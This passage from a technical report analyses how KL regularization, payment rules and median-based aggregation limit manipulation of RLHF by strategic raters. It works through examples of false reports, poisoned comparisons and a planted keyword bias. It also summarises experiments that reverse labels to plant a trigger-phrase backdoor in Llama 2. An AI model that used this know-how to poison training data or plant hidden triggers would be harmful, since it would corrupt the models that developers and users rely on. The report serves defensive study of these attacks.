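The first term doesn't depend on what she reports. Her utility after the payment is therefore the full regularized objective, including her own true reward, minus that term. The developer maximizes this objective for the reported rewards, so she does best by reporting her true reward, whatever the others do.

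The payment works by charging her for the KL penalty. If she is the only rater, the policy without her is the reference policy, so the formula reduces to β × KL. In the opening example with β = 1, she pays 0.11 if she is truthful, which leaves her with a utility of 0.62. If she doubles her gap, she pays 0.33 and is left with 0.55. As β goes to zero, the payments become those of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard auction rule in which each participant pays for the harm they cause the others.

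Sun and colleagues apply this kind of payment to fine-tuning and extend it to other penalties on distance, such as the chi-squared divergence. Under their rule, a group has no reason to misstate its rewards or to overstate its size, which would have much the same effect as doubling its rewards. They also prove that for the KL and chi-squared penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the provider's reward model for a group is wrong by up to e on any response, the group, if it has w members, can gain at most 2we by lying.

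In one of the Llama-2-7B experiments, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a humorous one. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries that scored well on general quality. The first group tried exaggerating its size and subtracting part of the other group's reward from its own. Both lies helped it when there were no payments, but honesty was best when there were. The second finding is less informative because the team chose the best model from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report, and the theorem guarantees that honesty is optimal with payments for any fixed set.

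Computing the payments exactly takes a lot of compute, because the developer needs the policy that training would have produced without each group. Ten groups therefore require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping those runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but can produce negative payments. The developer can instead reuse checkpoints from the main run, which needs no extra training. But those checkpoints depend on the group's own report, so the guarantee that honesty is optimal no longer strictly holds.

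A more basic problem for a developer who hires raters is that a truthful participant in these papers reports what she wants, while the tram rater is instructed to say which response is more informative. A payment scheme would charge her for her influence and stop her from overstating how much she wants A, but it would give her no reason to follow that instruction.

### Exact honesty without payments

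Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that paying and charging raters is often impractical, and they ask what a developer can achieve without doing so. They show that one strategic rater out of k can make an existing method produce a policy that is almost as bad as possible, and that any exactly strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the optimal welfare in the worst case.

Their example of a ruined policy uses a feature that nobody cares about, the number of headings in a response. All but one of the raters care mildly about how informative a response is, and the last cares only about mentions of a certain builder. Response A is informative. Response B is uninformative, barely mentions the builder, and has a great many headings. The last rater claims to care about headings as strongly as the system allows, and her claim outweighs the mild preferences of all the others combined. The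 system therefore always produces B, which gives her a tiny benefit and deprives everyone else of nearly all of theirs.

The policies in this analysis carry no KL penalty. The developer maximizes average reward, and when the paper discusses an existing method that has a penalty, it drops the penalty to simplify the notation. The results therefore describe β = 0, where the policy always chooses the response with the higher reward, however small the lead. A penalty reduces the effect of the false claim in the example. In one version, A's total reward is 0.99, and the false claim raises B's from 0.1 to 0.995. With no regularization, B's probability goes from 0 to 100%. With a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, it goes from 0.01% to 51% at β = 0.1 and from 29% to 50% at β = 1. The rater still does great harm, but B's lead is so small that the policy ends up close to the reference.

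The limit of 1/k is harder to avoid because it applies to every strategyproof way of turning reports into a policy, with or without a penalty. The proof treats raters as voters and relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance. A strategyproof voting rule must be a lottery over simple rules, each of which either always picks one fixed voter's favourite or only chooses between two fixed options. Suppose every rater has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, while a compromise response is worth nearly 1 to everybody. Because there are many possible compromises and the rule is fixed before the raters report, it seldom picks the one they like. A single rater's favourite provides only 1/k of the available welfare.

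Regularized training can do much better on this example because it is only approximately strategyproof. Take 100 raters and 200 responses that are equally common under the reference policy: the raters' 100 favourites, the compromise that everyone likes, and 99 responses that nobody wants. With β = 0.1, the tilted policy for the average reward produces the compromise 99% of the time, and no rater could gain more than 5 points by lying, whatever the raters' preferences. With β = 1, no rater could gain more than 0.5 points, but the policy produces the compromise only 1.3% of the time and achieves about 2% of the optimal welfare, so it has most of the welfare loss that exact strategyproofness would cause.

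Kleine Buening and colleagues also settle for approximate honesty, which they achieve by using a median. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a confidence region around the estimates. It takes the median weight for each feature and picks the policy with the best value under the least favourable medians that the confidence regions allow. The median limits the gain from exaggerating because a rater who is already above it can't raise it by claiming an even higher weight.

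With k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying scales as √(d/n), and the loss of welfare scales roughly as √(d/k) + k√(d/n). Because of the factor of k in the second term, each rater must make a very large number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, 100 raters and 10 features need 100,000 comparisons from each rater before that term falls to 1, which is more than Stiennon and colleagues collected from all their raters. A KL penalty needs no separate model of each rater and no assumption about features, but it keeps the policy close to the reference even where the raters all agree that the reference is bad.

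Adding a KL penalty to the median rule undermines its protection against misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the rule is exactly strategyproof when the weights are perfectly known, but their proof uses only the sign of each median. An unregularized policy pushes a feature as far as it can in the direction of that sign, so the size of the median is irrelevant. Under a KL penalty, the policy also depends on the size, so raters can shift it by exaggerating. Suppose three raters favour A over B by 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The median is 0.5, and with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks A and B equally often, the model answers A 62% of the time. If the middle rater claims a gap of 1 or more, the median rises to 1 and A's probability to 73%. The first rater could achieve the same by claiming 1. If all three claim the highest value the system accepts, the median rises to that value,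 which undoes much of the regularization.

### The cost of moving the policy

The penalty's strength also determines how many false reports a manipulator needs. Suppose honest raters are evenly split but the reference policy answers A only 5% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes a reward shift of 2.94β. The table shows the share of comparisons A must win to produce this shift, and how many false reports the manipulator must add per hundred honest ones on an isolated pair.

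| β | Reward shift | Share of comparisons won by A | False reports per 100 honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 54% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 57% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 81% | 168 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 95% | 900 |
| 2 | 5.89 | 99.7% | 18,000 |

For small β, the number of reports for A that the manipulator must supply is nearly proportional to β. Above about β = 0.5, it grows exponentially, because each additional report adds less to the log-odds when most reports already favor A. At β = 1, the manipulator has to supply nine tenths of all the data.

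These figures assume that the manipulator can only vote for A or B. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies a more capable attacker, who writes new comparisons and adds them to an existing dataset to steer training towards a chosen target policy. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, the developer penalizes large weights when fitting it, and the attacker can find a pair of responses that differ by any desired amount on any feature.

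Being free to choose which pairs to compare changes how quickly the number of false comparisons an attacker needs grows with β. Suppose there is one feature, A and B differ by 1 on it, there are no honest data, and the penalty is half the squared weight. If the attacker can only compare A with B, raising A's probability from 5% to 50% takes 59 false comparisons with β = 1 and more than 2,100 with β = 2. If the attacker can choose the pairs, it takes 32 and 125. The attacker does this by comparing responses that differ less than A and B do. The reward model's predictions for such pairs stay uncertain, so each additional false report still affects the fit, whereas the model soon predicts with confidence that A beats B, and further reports of that result change the fit little.

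Doubling β roughly quadruples the number in the second case. The target policy requires rewards proportional to β, and the number of well-chosen comparisons needed to hold a weight in place against the fitting penalty grows with the square of the weight. A similar term appears in Nika and colleagues' general bound for regularized RLHF. For an existing dataset of N comparisons, they prove that some successful attack needs at most on the order of

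C₁ β² ( KL(target ‖ reference) − τ )² + C₂ N

added comparisons, where τ is the KL divergence from the target that the attacker tolerates. C₁ and C₂ depend on how well the existing data cover the features, and C₁ also depends on how the trained policy still differs from the target.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of comparisons an attacker needs, so it doesn't prove that doubling β quadruples that number. A better attack might need far fewer, and the true minimum might grow more slowly with β or hardly at all. The bound's second term also doesn't depend on β. With a large honest dataset and a small β, this term can dominate, and the bound then gives almost no information about the effect of regularization.

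To guarantee protection, a developer would need a lower bound on the number of comparisons any successful attack requires. Nika and colleagues prove one for DPO, which fits the policy to comparisons directly. The bound grows with the squared distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, and β doesn't appear in it explicitly. They subtract the size of the existing dataset from the bound, so it rules out no attacks if the dataset is large. For regularized RLHF they prove only upper bounds. The exponential numbers of comparisons in the table are true minimums, but only for a manipulator confined to an isolated pair.

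### A different kind of adversary

Some papers describe the KL penalty as protection against an adversary who tampers with rewards, which sounds like a direct answer to manipulation. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly what that protection covers. They prove that maximizing expected reward minus β × KL is equivalent to a game in which the developer picks a policy and an imaginary opponent then changes the rewards to make it perform as badly as possible. If the opponent subtracts a(y) from the reward of each response y, the changes must satisfy

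Σ π_ref(y) exp( a(y)/β ) ≤ 1

so the opponent has to pay for lowering some rewards by raising others. (The paper writes the strength of the penalty as 1/β.) The most damaging choice is a(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which takes most from the responses that training has made more likely.

The manipulated tram rewards are 0.41 for A and 0 for B. With a reference policy that answers A 20% of the time and β = 1, the tilted policy answers A 27% of the time. The opponent then lowers A's reward by 0.31 and raises B's by 0.10, so both equal 0.10. This is also the value of the regularized objective, and the policy earns at least this much under any change the opponent is allowed to make. Weaker regularization shrinks the set of changes that this guarantee covers.

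The opponent in this game moves after the developer has fixed the policy, whereas a rater who misreports moves first, and the developer then optimizes the policy for the distorted rewards. In this example, the honest rewards lie outside the protected set around the distorted ones, though in other cases they might lie inside it. Undoing the ten false reports subtracts 0.41 from A's reward and leaves B's unchanged. The sum in the constraint is then 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 = 1.1, which is too large.

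Even when the guarantee applies, it protects only the expected reward and doesn't limit how much the model's answers change. In the tram example, every policy earns the same honest reward, so the developer loses none of it even with β = 0.1, where the false reports make the model answer A nearly every time.

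## Theory: conditions under which a KL penalty stops limiting manipulation

With β = 0.1, a reward shift of 0.02 can raise the probability of any set of responses by at most 5 percentage points. The proof assumes a single round of training that starts from a fixed reference policy and reaches the exact optimum, with a known β and finite rewards. Real training often violates at least one of these assumptions.

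### Repeated rounds

Many developers train in rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the current model's responses, refit the reward model and train again. Chen and colleagues note that developers often replace the reference policy with a newer model between rounds. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference and the same shift Δ is present every time, each round adds Δ/β to the log-odds of response A, so T rounds add TΔ/β.

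With Δ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, one round moves A from 50% to 55%, and ten rounds move it to 88%. The final policy is 0.33 nats from the original, but a developer who measured only the distance from the latest reference would see no more than 0.005 nats in any round.

Ten rounds with a moving reference give the same policy as one round with β ten times smaller. The earlier results on weak regularization therefore carry over, including the exception for manipulations that don't reverse the ranking. For example, if honest ratings put A's reward 0.5 below the alternative's and false reports raise it by 0.3, the manipulation increases A's probability by 11 percentage points after ten rounds at β = 1, but by practically nothing after a hundred.

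The manipulator may stop after the first round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) got the best results by refitting the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds. If the developer does this and each round adds the same amount of honest data, the old false reports shift the reward by about Δ/2 in the second round, Δ/3 in the third and so on. Ten rounds then add 2.9Δ/β, which takes A to 64%. If the developer uses only the latest comparisons, A stays at 55% indefinitely, because the new reference already contains the first shift and honest raters, who find the responses equally good, don't reverse it. With a fixed reference, A would return to 50% as soon as the false reports were gone.

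Chen and colleagues study a compromise, in which the reference is a geometric mixture with weight α on the current policy and 1 − α on the original one. For a persistent shift, the total added to the log-odds approaches

Δ / [ β(1 − α) ]

In the example above, A ends at 60% with α = 0.5 and at 88% with α = 0.9. With α = 1, it keeps rising towards 100%.

Their own theorems concern IPO, where rewards also depend on which responses raters compare. If a fraction λ of the compared responses come from the current policy and raters rank the responses consistently, the policy concentrates on the top-ranked response to a degree that depends on λ/[β(1 − α)]. If preferences are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy may never settle. In their three-response example, it oscillates whenever α = 1 and λ is above zero, however strong the regularization. They also simulated training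 on preferences built from a public dataset of human ratings, with 4,924 consistently ranked sets of four responses and 118 cyclic ones. Raising α or λ/β made the final policies more extreme in the consistent sets and the oscillations larger in the cyclic ones.

A fixed reference policy prevents shifts from accumulating. After a hundred rounds, the optimum is the reference policy tilted by the hundredth reward model alone. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a performance guarantee for many rounds with a fixed reference, provided that some reward function available to the learner is within a given error of the true reward on every response. The algorithm requires the size of that error as an input, which would be hard for a developer facing manipulation to know in advance.

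Wolf and colleagues provide some experimental support for restarting each round from the original model. They trained a small language model for four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy over-optimized in the second round and never recovered. Runs that restarted from the original model were the most robust, although restarting discards whatever the earlier policies had learned. Nobody manipulated the labels in these experiments. β was only 0.0001, so the starting point probably mattered more than the penalty.

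Shifts can accumulate even without a reward model. Users of image generators often pick the best of several images, and the chosen images end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on such choices maximizes the expected reward that drives them. If users choose from a large set with probability proportional to exp(r), each round is a tilt with β = 1, so a persistent shift of 0.02 moves A from 50% to 88% in a hundred rounds. Mixing in real data works a little like anchoring the reference. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend the model in image experiments with malicious choices.

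### Average KL budgets

Some developers set a target for the average KL divergence and let a controller adjust β to meet it, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is about the tram line, and the reference policy names a certain builder in 1% of its answers. Raising that to 60% costs

0.6 × log(0.60/0.01) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.99) ≈ 2.1 nats

on that prompt, but only 0.002 nats on average. If the target is 8 nats, this is far too little to make the controller raise β.

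Whether a developer fixes β or the average KL, the optimum applies one β to every prompt. A prompt's frequency cancels out because it multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so raising a response's probability from 1% to 60% takes a reward shift of 5β whether the prompt is common or rare. An average budget therefore doesn't in itself make the policy easier to move on rare prompts than a fixed β does. But a developer who fixes β knows how far a given reward shift can move the policy on any prompt, whereas fixing the average KL lets the rewards on ordinary prompts determine β.

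If those rewards are normally distributed with spread σ, the tilted policy is σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference, so a target of 8 nats leads to β = σ/4. A shift of 0.5 then raises the builder's share from 1% to

- 7% if σ = 1,
- 60% if σ = 0.4,
- more than 99% if σ = 0.2.

When the reward model distinguishes less between ordinary responses, the controller lowers β further to use up the KL budget, which leaves a rare prompt more exposed to manipulation. Adding prompts on which every response scores the same has a similar effect. If they make up half of the training set, the other prompts have to average 16 nats of KL, and β falls from σ/4 to about σ/5.7.

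A developer could instead limit the divergence on each prompt. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states its constraints this way. A limit of 0.5 nats would stop the builder's share at 22%. The limit has to be tight, because with 8 nats available on every prompt, the model could always give an answer that it used to give once in 3,000 times. But changes of style alone can easily use several nats in a long response, so a limit tight enough to stop manipulation might also stop useful training.

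### Extreme rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that average reward can rise enormously with only a small KL divergence whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of high values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the reward of a reference response exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces one of these responses once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average reward by more than 100. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08.

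The new policy gives an ordinary response 9,999 times out of 10,000. If true utility is not heavy-tailed, its average therefore hardly changes, and the whole increase in reward comes from error in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

A larger β doesn't solve this. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, so the tilted policy doesn't exist and the objective has no maximum. (A model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded, but they can still be large enough for the problem to arise in practice.) Where training ends up depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would probably both grow very large under a fixed β. They expect true utility to stay near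 its original level if a developer caps the KL divergence or steers it to a target, because training would give up response quality to get more extreme rewards at the same KL divergence.

The policy that stays at 0.003 nats is nearly useless to a manipulator, though, because by Pinsker's inequality no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2), which is 4 percentage points here. A rater who wants users to see A often gains only if the policy moves much further, which it does when a reward is extreme relative to β. If all other rewards are zero, a response with reference probability q makes up half of the output once its reward reaches about β log(1/q), which is 41β for q = 10⁻¹⁸. Unanimous false labels could produce such a reward if the developer doesn't regularize the reward model.

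Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. A search for adversarial inputs found a text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only 0.02. So heavy tails don't seem to be a problem for ordinary reward models of this kind, but these tests didn't address how the tails look after deliberate manipulation.

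They also prove that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit. Manipulation breaks the independence assumption almost by definition, because the manipulator adds error to responses that honest raters like less.

### Bounding the reward

If every reward lies between 0 and R, the tilted policy exists at every β, and a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most R√(K/2). Bounding the rewards also limits the reward gap that false reports can create, but this helps only if R is not much larger than β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, suppose a manipulation gives the maximum reward to a response with 1% probability under the reference policy and the minimum reward to all others. The tilted policy then produces that response more than 99% of the time.

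*Reward Shaping* describes the practical effect.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), lowering the ceiling on rewards had much the same effect as raising β from 0.01 to 0.1. Both reduced the score from the reward model and improved the win rate.

A ceiling on rewards has drawbacks too. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. A ceiling also creates ties. If honest rewards are 1.5 for B and 0.8 for A, a ceiling of 1 lowers B's reward to 1, so a manipulator needs to raise A's by only 0.2 to match it.

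Another approach is to make the reward model cautious about unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training with such a model avoided reward hacking without a KL penalty. It would be risky to assume the same holds for manipulation, because false reports can favour responses that are already familiar. The same problem affects Yu and colleagues' correction for best-of-n.

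### The chi-squared penalty

Developers can also change the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularization is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. They add a penalty on the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ π_ref(y) [ π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 ]²

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability grows, while the chi-squared divergence depends on the factor itself. Raising a response's probability from 1% to 60% adds about six times as much KL divergence as raising it from 50% to 88%, but sixty times as much chi-squared divergence. In the guarantee for chi-squared regularization, the amount of data a developer needs depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match. Without a similarly cautious method, the amount can depend on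 how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

A chi-squared penalty limits the gain in average reward even for many heavy-tailed reward distributions. The gain is at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ², so the penalty works whenever that standard deviation is finite. The policy that gained extra reward with a KL divergence of 0.003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹⁰. Zhang and colleagues prove similar limits for the wider family of Rényi divergences when the tails fall at least as fast as a stretched exponential.

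Against manipulation the record is mixed. As the comparison in the best-of-n section showed, a chi-squared penalty holds a 1% response to 6% where KL allows 60%. But suppose honest rewards are equal and the penalty is (β/2)χ². A shift of Δ then raises A's probability by

p(1 − p)Δ/β

until some response reaches zero. For small shifts, this is the same gain as under KL. For common responses it can be worse. With an even reference, β = 0.1 and 55% of the vote, A gets 88% under KL and 100% under chi-squared.

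Huang and colleagues' method combines the two penalties, which keeps any response from disappearing. With β KL + (β/2)χ², A gets 74% in that example, and the 1% response rises to only 4%. Part of the improvement comes from having two penalties instead of one.

### Stopping early

Training approaches the tilted policy gradually. In an idealized method called the natural policy gradient, the log-odds between two responses change at a rate equal to their reward gap minus β times the change so far. After training for a time t, a shift has added

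(Δ/β) × [ 1 − exp(−βt) ]

to the log-odds, instead of the full Δ/β. This is never more than tΔ, so stopping at time t protects at least as well as full training with β = 1/t. With β = 0.01 and t = 10, the effective β is about 0.105.

Later rounds can remove this protection, along with the extra protection that small gradients give rare responses, because the training times add up if each round continues from the previous policy. Wolf and colleagues likewise conclude that early stopping matters most when developers don't restart from the original model.

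### Dividing by the reward spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with large groups this normalization replaces β with βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards on that prompt. The effect of a reward shift Δ then depends on Δ/(βσ), so the same manipulation has more effect on prompts where the policy's rewards vary less.

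The worst case is a prompt where manipulation creates the only difference in reward between responses. If A and B are the only responses and A leads by Δ, then σ is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the lead by σ cancels Δ and leaves a normalized gap of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is at least 2 however small the lead. The next table applies Vojnovic and Yun's formulas to the tram example, where the reference policy gives A a probability of 20% and one false report in a hundred has turned an even vote into 51–49.

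| β | Ordinary KL-regularized training | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 0.04 | 40% | 97% | 99.9% |

The GRPO columns are calculated assuming that the reward model gives each response a fixed score. Without the false report, the policy would answer A 20% of the time in every cell.

Part of the difference comes from GRPO's penalty, which at a stable policy behaves like the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. But an ordinary KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses that version for rewards of 0 and 1. Each round's log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus

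1 / [ β √( p(1 − p) + ε ) ]

where p is the previous round's success rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 1 and a negligible ε, counting A as the success, repeated rounds settle at 68%. For a general lead Δ, the constant dampens the effect only when Δ is about as small as √ε. If ε is 0.00001, that means leads of around 0.003.

GRPO reinforces rare responses especially strongly. In a group of 16 that contains one A, A's normalized reward is 3.9, however small its lead in raw reward. But when A's probability is 1%, 85% of groups will contain no A. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that in an idealized setting, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, a rescaled version of the success probability p. This function's slope is five times as large at p = 1% as at p = 50%.

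Vojnovic and Yun show that leaving out the division and reweighting the penalty restores the usual RLHF objective. A developer can also subtract the KL penalty from each reward before normalizing. The division then rescales the reward and the penalty by the same number, which preserves their ratio, so in the idealized case the stable policy is again the tilted one, and the shift enters as Δ/β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) treats this rescaling of the penalty as a flaw, but it is an advantage for limiting manipulation.

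### Sampling temperature

The developer can change the effect of a shift even after training by changing the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a single token decides the answer, such as "Yes" or "No", this divides the log-odds by T, so the shift contributes Δ/(βT) to them.

Lowering T still differs from lowering β, because it also magnifies the reference policy's own preference. In the tram example, the honest policy answers A 20% of the time at T = 1 and 6% at T = 0.5. With β = 1, the ten false reports raise these figures to 27% and 12%, so lowering T reduces the gain from 7 percentage points to 6. With β = 0.1, the reports raise the figures to 94% and 99.5%, so lowering T increases the gain from 74 points to 94. At T = 0 the model always gives the likelier answer, so the false reports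 change its answer to A only if Δ exceeds 1.39β.

The effect of temperature is harder to predict for longer answers, because it acts on each token separately. Suppose 60% of answers favour the tram but open with ten equally common words, while the other 40% all open with the same word. At T = 0, the model always starts with that word and argues against the tram. A manipulator would gain nothing by slightly raising the probability of every favourable answer, but could make the model always favour the tram by making one favourable opening the most common.

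## Experiments: biased and poisoned rewards under varied regularization and varied n

Few experiments vary β with a manipulated reward, and in those the researchers corrupted the labels themselves instead of recruiting raters with something to gain. Most of the evidence comes from reward models that are biased or inaccurate but were not manipulated. This difference matters little for the step from reward to policy, because the tilt by exp(r/β) is the same whatever caused the error in r. If a product name gains 0.3 of reward, it spreads equally far whether the gain was accidental or a rater promoted the name on purpose.

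The baseline is a bigger problem. The gain from manipulation should be measured against a policy trained without it, but most experiments compare the same model before and after training, so the measured gain includes changes that honest training would also have caused.

### Corrupted labels at different values of β

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They reversed 4% or 5% of the labels and added a trigger phrase to the prompts of those comparisons. A model that learns from the false labels gives harmful answers only when the phrase appears. The team scored answers with and without the phrase using a reward model trained on clean labels, and took the difference as the poisoning score. At both percentages, a lower β produced a higher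 score.

This score approximates the manipulation gain, because both answers come from one model trained at one β, and honest training would give the trigger phrase no meaning. But every label on a prompt with the trigger was false, so the experiment covers only a manipulation that reverses the honest ranking on those prompts. Theory predicts that the gain from such a manipulation rises steadily as β falls, while a manipulation that only narrows the honest gap should lose its effect at low β.

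In DPO, β also determines how far a single label can move the policy. The loss on a comparison depends on β times the change in the log-odds between its two responses. To predict a recorded label with 95% confidence, the policy must change those log-odds by 2.94/β, which is 5.9 with β = 0.5 and 29 with β = 0.1.

The length of training also matters, because a short run won't get that far. With β fixed at 0.1 and 4% of the labels reversed at random, the poisoning score was 0.41 after two passes through the data and 3.02 after five. With 5% reversed, the score rose from 2.12 to 4.26 between the same two points.

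The effect of the number of false labels was less regular. After five passes, reversing 1% of the labels gave a score of 0.36, about the same as the 0.34 from reversing 0.1%, while reversing 4% gave 3.02. The formula for an isolated pair doesn't predict this jump, because all labels on prompts with the trigger were false at every level. The model probably needs a certain number of examples before it learns to respond to the trigger. That number seems to depend on the model, since Google's Gemma 7B already scored 1.8 at 1%.

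Pathmanathan and colleagues also compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used to train a policy against a separate reward model. With β = 0.1 and 10% of the labels reversed at random, the two methods were about equally vulnerable, as the theory suggests, since both target the same tilted policy.

### Faulty rewards at different values of β

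In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied β without manipulating the reward model. They trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO at β = 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, using reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters fitted to the same comparisons. With the smaller reward model, average benchmark performance dropped sharply as β fell. The larger one was more robust, and its best result came at a lower β than the smaller one's. They settled on 0.05 for small reward models and 0.0325 for large ones.

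So the harm from weak regularization depends on how much error the reward contains. This offers some reassurance to a developer with a good reward model, but perhaps not much about manipulation. A larger reward model makes fewer mistakes of its own, but it may learn a consistent pattern of false labels as well as it learns a true one, or better.

Scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with another model's, moved the other way. They were highest at the lowest β, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. GPT-4 had also made the comparisons used to train the reward models, so weak regularization gave the labeller more of what it preferred and weakened abilities that its labels measured poorly. A manipulator would have the same role as GPT-4, but would choose labels for its own gain.

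Longer training had a similar effect. When the team ran PPO for three passes instead of one, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but the mathematics score peaked at the end of the first pass, and the score on a test of following precise instructions peaked halfway through that pass. This fits the finding in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the reference. If the same holds for manipulation, β matters mainly because it limits how far the policy moves, and stopping earlier would have much the same effect.

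Ivison and colleagues didn't rescale their rewards, yet they found PPO robust to large differences in the output range of their reward models. This fits the theory less well, because in theory that range matters as much as β does, and β mattered a good deal in their sweep. Their version of PPO standardizes its estimates of how much better each action is than expected, which could hide differences in scale during a short run. But that wouldn't explain why β still mattered, and the paper doesn't resolve the question.

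Both sweeps used models from the Llama 2 generation, released in 2023. Current systems have very different reward models and training runs, so a developer can infer little about them from the β at which performance started to decline. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold for them, because it follows from the objective.

### A planted bias at one value of β

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers carried a bias. They trained it on two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the other was poor and harmful but did not mention it. The resulting model mentioned "AI" 42% of the time on such prompts, compared with 12% on other prompts.

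The model then went through ordinary RLHF. It wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison. Only the winner contained the keyword in 41% of comparisons, and only the loser did in 0.12%. When people judged the answers to about a thousand of the prompts, the corresponding figures were 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself. When two answers differed mainly in whether they contained it, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79% of the time.

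The reward model learned to reward the keyword "AI" even though no rater lied. On pairs of answers with similar content, it gave the version with the keyword 0.61 more reward on average and ranked it higher 77% of the time. Both PPO and DPO then raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%.

The PPO runs used β = 0.001 with a reward spread of 3.9. β was therefore about 1/3,900 of the spread, which is less than a hundredth of the weakest setting that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries. At that β, the cap on a reward shift's effect reaches 99 percentage points once the shift exceeds 0.011. A result of 100% is therefore compatible with the theory, but almost any other result would have been too.

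In the DPO runs, with β = 0.1, the reward that the policy implies (β times the log of a text's probability relative to the reference) was on average 0.52 higher for the version of each matched pair with the keyword. Dividing by β gives a rise of 5.2 in log-odds, which predicts that the starting rate of 19% would increase to about 98%. This prediction agrees with the observed rate partly because the implied reward comes from the policy itself. Still, the agreement shows that the preference measured on texts written by another model, GPT-4.1-mini, was about as strong as the change in the trained model's own answers.

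The answers with the keyword really were better, so an accurate reward model would have promoted them too. Most of the rise from 19% to 100% is therefore not a manipulation gain in this report's sense. Hahm and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, without the planted correlation. They fitted new reward models to the biased comparisons and used them to train the clean models with PPO. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama.

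These rises probably understate the gain slightly. When the team used an unbiased reward model to select among the clean models' answers, the keyword rate fell by 2 to 3 points as the number of candidates increased. Training with an unbiased reward model might have lowered the rate too.

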